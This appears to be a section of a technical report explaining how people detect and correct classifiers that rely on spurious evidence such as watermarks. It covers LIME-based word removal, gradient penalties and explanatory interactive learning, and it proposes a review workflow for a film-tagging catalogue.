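Ten crowd workers each saw ten posts, with the ten words that LIME ranked highest in each, and marked words that the classifier shouldn't use. The researchers deleted each worker's words and trained a new classifier without them, making ten in all. Five new workers then reviewed each classifier, which led to 50 more, and a third round produced 250. The workers knew nothing about machine learning, and nobody told them that the researchers would test the classifiers on separate religious and atheist websites.

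Accuracy on those websites rose over the three rounds. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average, so a chain of three workers needed just under 11 minutes. By the end, a chain had removed about 200 words. At least half of the workers had chosen 174 of those, so the improvement didn't depend on one person's unusual choices.

No group picked words without explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much LIME contributed. Some workers might have picked "Posting" from a plain list of frequent words. The task was also unusually convenient, because software can delete a word cleanly and the classifier made only one decision. In a film catalogue, an editor might want to stop "Venice" from counting towards "serial killer" while keeping it for "Italy", so deletions would have to apply separately to each tag.

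### Penalising the wrong evidence

Deleting a pixel from every photo makes no sense, because the same pixel may show a watermark in one photo and a hoof in another. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead let a person mark the irrelevant parts of each training item, and added a penalty for relying on them. Training minimises

$$L=\underbrace{\sum_n\sum_k -y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_n\sum_d\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k\log\hat y_{nk}\Bigr)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}.$$

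- $y_{nk}$ is 1 if class $k$ is correct for item $n$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the model's score for that class.
- $x_{nd}$ is part $d$ of item $n$, such as one pixel.
- $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked that part as irrelevant and 0 otherwise.
- The derivative measures how much the scores would change if that part changed slightly.
- $\theta_i$ are the model's own weights, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the second and third terms count.

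Suppose two models choose between "horse" and "no horse", and both give "horse" a score of 0.9 on a photo with a horse and a watermark. The first term is $-\ln 0.9=0.105$ for each, so ordinary training doesn't favour either. But the first model's raw score rises by 3 for each unit of brightness in the watermark, while the second model's doesn't depend on the watermark. With two classes and a score of $p=0.9$, the derivative for the first model is $(1-2p)\times 3=-2.4$, and its square is 5.76. If $\lambda_1=0.02$, the penalty adds 0.115 to the first model's total and nothing to the second's, so training now favours the second model.

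Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the first two terms are about the same size. If it is far too high, the model does no better than guessing. Engineers normally choose such a setting by trying several values and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out items, but that would fail here because the held-out photos also have the watermark, so a model that used it would still score well.

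They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In training, the shade of the square depended on the digit. In the test it was random, and an ordinary network got only 55% right. With the squares marked as irrelevant, the network got 96% right, the same as on digits without squares.

In another test, on small coloured patterns, changing the rule the network used took about 1,000 marked examples, or 5% of the data, but only 50 if every training batch included some of them. A reviewer therefore wouldn't have to mark a whole catalogue, though real photos are harder than these patterns.

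The formula doesn't quite suit media tags. It adds up the scores of all the classes before taking the derivative, so marking the watermark discourages the model from using it for any tag, including "stock photo", for which it is good evidence. A tagger would need a separate set of marks for each tag. Ross and colleagues call penalising individual classes a natural extension but didn't try it.

Their method can also help reviewers who don't know what the right evidence is. The software trains a model, marks as irrelevant the evidence that model relied on most, and trains another. After a few rounds, an expert can compare several accurate models that use different evidence and pick the most sensible one.

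### Correcting a model through its explanations

Teso and Kersting made such corrections part of a repeating loop, which they call explanatory interactive learning. The model picks an item, usually one it predicts with low confidence, and shows a person its prediction and a LIME explanation. The person corrects the prediction if it is wrong. If the prediction is right but the explanation isn't, the person marks the parts that shouldn't matter. Software then makes copies of the item with those parts changed at random, gives them the same label, adds them to the training data, and retrains the model. For the horse photo, the copies would show the same horse with different content in the corner, all labelled "horse".

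Adding altered copies to the training data works with any model the catalogue can retrain. On pictures of clothing with misleading squares in the corners, one altered copy per training picture raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%. But the researchers simulated the user, who found every irrelevant part and never marked a relevant one.

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) tried a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty on the PASCAL horse photos. They used five of the 20 tags and marked where the watermark was. Afterwards the heatmaps no longer highlighted the watermark, but accuracy on the test photos fell from 78% to 73%.

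Some loss is expected because the model could no longer use the watermarks in the test photos, but that probably doesn't explain all of it. If the five classes were about equally large and a fifth of the horse photos had the watermark, missing all of those horses would lower the score by only four points. Still, an engineer who relied on the usual test score might undo a good repair. A fairer test would use photos of horses without the watermark and photos of other subjects with it.

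In a second experiment, a network sorted images of sugar beet leaves into healthy and diseased with 99% accuracy, relying largely on the nutrient jelly under the leaves. A biologist ruled that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, and the researchers corrected the network by applying that ruling to every image. Its accuracy fell to 95%. But when they replaced the background in the test images with an average of whole images, the corrected network scored 82% and the original 50%. With ordinary colour photos of the same leaves, they couldn't fully stop the network from relying on the background.

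The biologist made one general decision, which software could carry out because it could tell leaf from background. This used the expert's time much better than marking images one by one would have.

### What a correction can miss

Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues compared six correction methods in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022). On clothing pictures with misleading squares, an uncorrected network got 58.3% right, and Ross and colleagues' penalty raised that to 89.4%, about the same as a network trained without the squares. A method that only rewarded attention to the right region did not affect accuracy.

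They also varied the quality of the feedback. When the marks covered only part of the square, the penalty still raised accuracy by 24.2 points, compared with 31.1 for complete marks. Altered copies raised accuracy by 29.4 points with complete marks but only 3.4 with partial marks, because part of the square remained in every copy. One of the other methods improved accuracy by 12 to 18 points even when the marks were arbitrary, so its gains can't be attributed to the feedback.

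On real photos of skin lesions, where the misleading cue was a coloured patch, none of the six methods raised accuracy. One of them, Ross and colleagues' penalty, led the network to use the dark corners of the photos, another misleading cue that the researchers hadn't known about. Discovering this was useful, but it shows that a reviewer has to inspect the explanations again after each repair.

The second inspection should use a different explanation method from the one that training was designed to change, because that one can make an incomplete repair look complete. Ross and colleagues' penalty works on input gradients. In the clothing test, a gradient heatmap of the corrected network showed no reliance on the square, but LIME still gave the square 27% of the highlighting, down from 58%.

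### Results since 2025

Most of the experiments so far simulated the person. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) tested 713 real people, all recruited online. Participants saw blurred photos with a box that supposedly marked what had led a model, which was fictitious, to detect a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it onto the face.

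In the first experiment, people's final boxes covered 80% of the face on average when the model's box had been right, and 69% when it had been wrong. Coverage was 88% on the easier photos and 62% on the harder ones. Whether the model's mistakes came early or late made little difference. So people without training can correct evidence quickly and fairly well. But the researchers had told them that the right evidence was a face, and 40% of the boxes were wrong, which was too many for people to become complacent. An operator might see one bad reason in a hundred and would have to judge what counts as bad.

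In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) tested Teso and Kersting's altered copies, Ross and colleagues' penalty, and both together on 1,830 photos, each showing one person. They wanted a network to classify the person as male or female based on the person rather than the surroundings. They too simulated the feedback, using existing outlines of the people.

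Accuracy was 74.6% without corrections. With corrections, it fell in 20 of the 22 settings tested and reached 75.4% in the best one, a gain of about two test photos. The overlap between the heatmap and the person, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.32 to as much as 0.50, but accuracy in that setting dropped to 66.1%. A better compromise had an overlap of 0.49 and an accuracy of 73.3%. Correcting photos on which the network was confident and right usually improved its focus more than correcting photos it was unsure about. This fits the problem of correct tags based on bad evidence, since a watermark makes a model confident.

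*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares recent explanation-based corrections with established methods that don't use explanations. It argues that earlier tests made the methods too easy to tune and so overestimated how well they would work in practice. In its procedure, SpRAy sorts the heatmaps into groups, and a person gives one verdict for all the photos in each group.

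Another option is to repair the data. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) breaks images into recurring visual elements and removes those that overlap most with a watermark. For three kinds of watermark, accuracy peaked after removing between 1.0% and 5.8% of the elements. If the data is clean, the fault can't return when the company trains its next model, which correcting one model doesn't guarantee. But the method ranks elements using the watermark's known position, so somebody has to find the watermark first.

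### Choosing what people inspect

A reviewer with time for ten explanations of the "serial killer" tag shouldn't spend it on ten that all highlight "killer". Ribeiro and colleagues' submodular pick chooses a small set of explanations that together cover as many influential words as possible. The table below covers five invented plots, with a 1 where a word is among LIME's top words for that plot.

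| Plot | killer | detective | victim | Venice | diary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Importance | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

The importance of word $j$ is $I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$, where $W_{ij}$ is the entry for plot $i$. (With real LIME output, the entries would be weights and not just ones and zeros.) "Killer" appears in four explanations, so its importance is $\sqrt4=2$. The value of a set of plots $V$ is the total importance of all the words that appear in at least one of them:

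$$c(V)=\sum_j \mathbf 1\bigl[\text{some plot } i \text{ in } V \text{ has } |W_{ij}|>0\bigr]\; I_j .$$

The method starts with plot A, which has the highest value at 2.00 + 1.41 + 1.41 = 4.82. It then adds the plot that contributes the most value from words not yet covered. B and C contribute nothing, D contributes 1.41 for "Venice", and E contributes 2.41 for "Venice" and "diary". A reviewer with time for two explanations therefore sees A and E, which together cover all five words. Picking the two plots with the most highlighted words could have produced A and B, and the reviewer would not have seen "Venice".

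Choosing one plot at a time doesn't always find the best set, but the set it finds has at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. This guarantee relies on the value being "submodular", which means that a plot never adds more to a set than it would to a smaller set within it.

In the word-removal experiment, workers who saw posts chosen this way removed more words than those who saw random posts (200 against 157) and produced better classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues developed the method only for text, because the same word can appear in many documents, but a patch of one photo has no exact counterpart in another. For images, SpRAy's groups of similar heatmaps can serve the same purpose.

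### Two groups with different jobs

Operators and model reviewers need different material, so a catalogue could divide the work between them. The following proposed workflow combines the methods above.

Operators confirm or reject each tag. The tool shows them evidence only where it is quick to check, such as the minute when a horse appears or the line of dialogue that contains an insult. When they reject a tag, they can choose between "not true" and "true, but against our rule". A separate, optional button lets them report an odd reason without affecting the tag.

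A smaller group reviews explanations tag by tag, starting with tags that operators have reported. Software selects about ten explanations for each tag or sorts the heatmaps into groups. At 20 seconds each, reading ten explanations for each of the Italian film collection's 85 tags would take less than five hours. Having operators read an explanation for every tag on all 5,595 films would take nearly 90 hours.

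Wang and colleagues show that people can work at this scale. Their reviewers judged 5,000 pairs, each made up of a class and a visual feature. For each pair, they saw only five images, along with heatmaps and versions of the images altered to exaggerate the feature.

When reviewers suspect a piece of evidence, they run the removal test on several items, because a highlight may be a false alarm. If the tests confirm the suspicion, they record the tag, the bad evidence, the test results and some examples. They could also describe the fault in words. *Clarify* (2024) presents an interface in which a user types a description of a misleading cue, sees how well it separates the model's errors from its correct predictions, and submits it for retraining.

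Engineers can then delete a word for one tag, clean the data, or penalise the model for relying on the marked regions. Wang and colleagues retrained only a network's last layer, using photos in which the misleading cues were weakest, and this reduced its bias with little loss of accuracy. Before releasing the repaired model, engineers should test it on items that have the tag without the bad evidence and on items that have the bad evidence without the tag. They should also run it on items that the old model left untagged, because these include the horses it missed.

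| Part of the workflow | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Operators check linked evidence | Mazes and similar tasks, with lay participants |
| Operators report odd reasons | Only the related task of moving boxes on blurred faces (Pesenti and colleagues) |
| Software selects explanations | Newsgroup posts, with crowd workers (Ribeiro and colleagues) |
| Reviewers judge evidence in bulk | ImageNet photos (Wang and colleagues) |
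| Engineers repair the model | Many image collections, mostly with simulated feedback |
| Separate jobs for operators and reviewers | Apparently nothing |

One objection is that operators see thousands of items that reviewers never open, so they may notice faults that a sample of ten would miss. The report button is meant for those faults, but busy operators may not press it. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) made image classifiers rely less on spurious evidence by using signals that annotators produce unintentionally while labelling, at no extra annotation cost. In a tagging tool, the scene that an operator jumps to before confirming "horse" might be a useful signal of this kind.

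A company that rents its model can't retrain it but can still use a fault report. It can crop out the watermarked corner before sending photos to the service, stop accepting "horse" automatically for photos from that source, or warn operators about the fault. An archive with a single cataloguer can't form two groups, but that person could confirm tags most of the week and set aside an hour to look through explanations one tag at a time.
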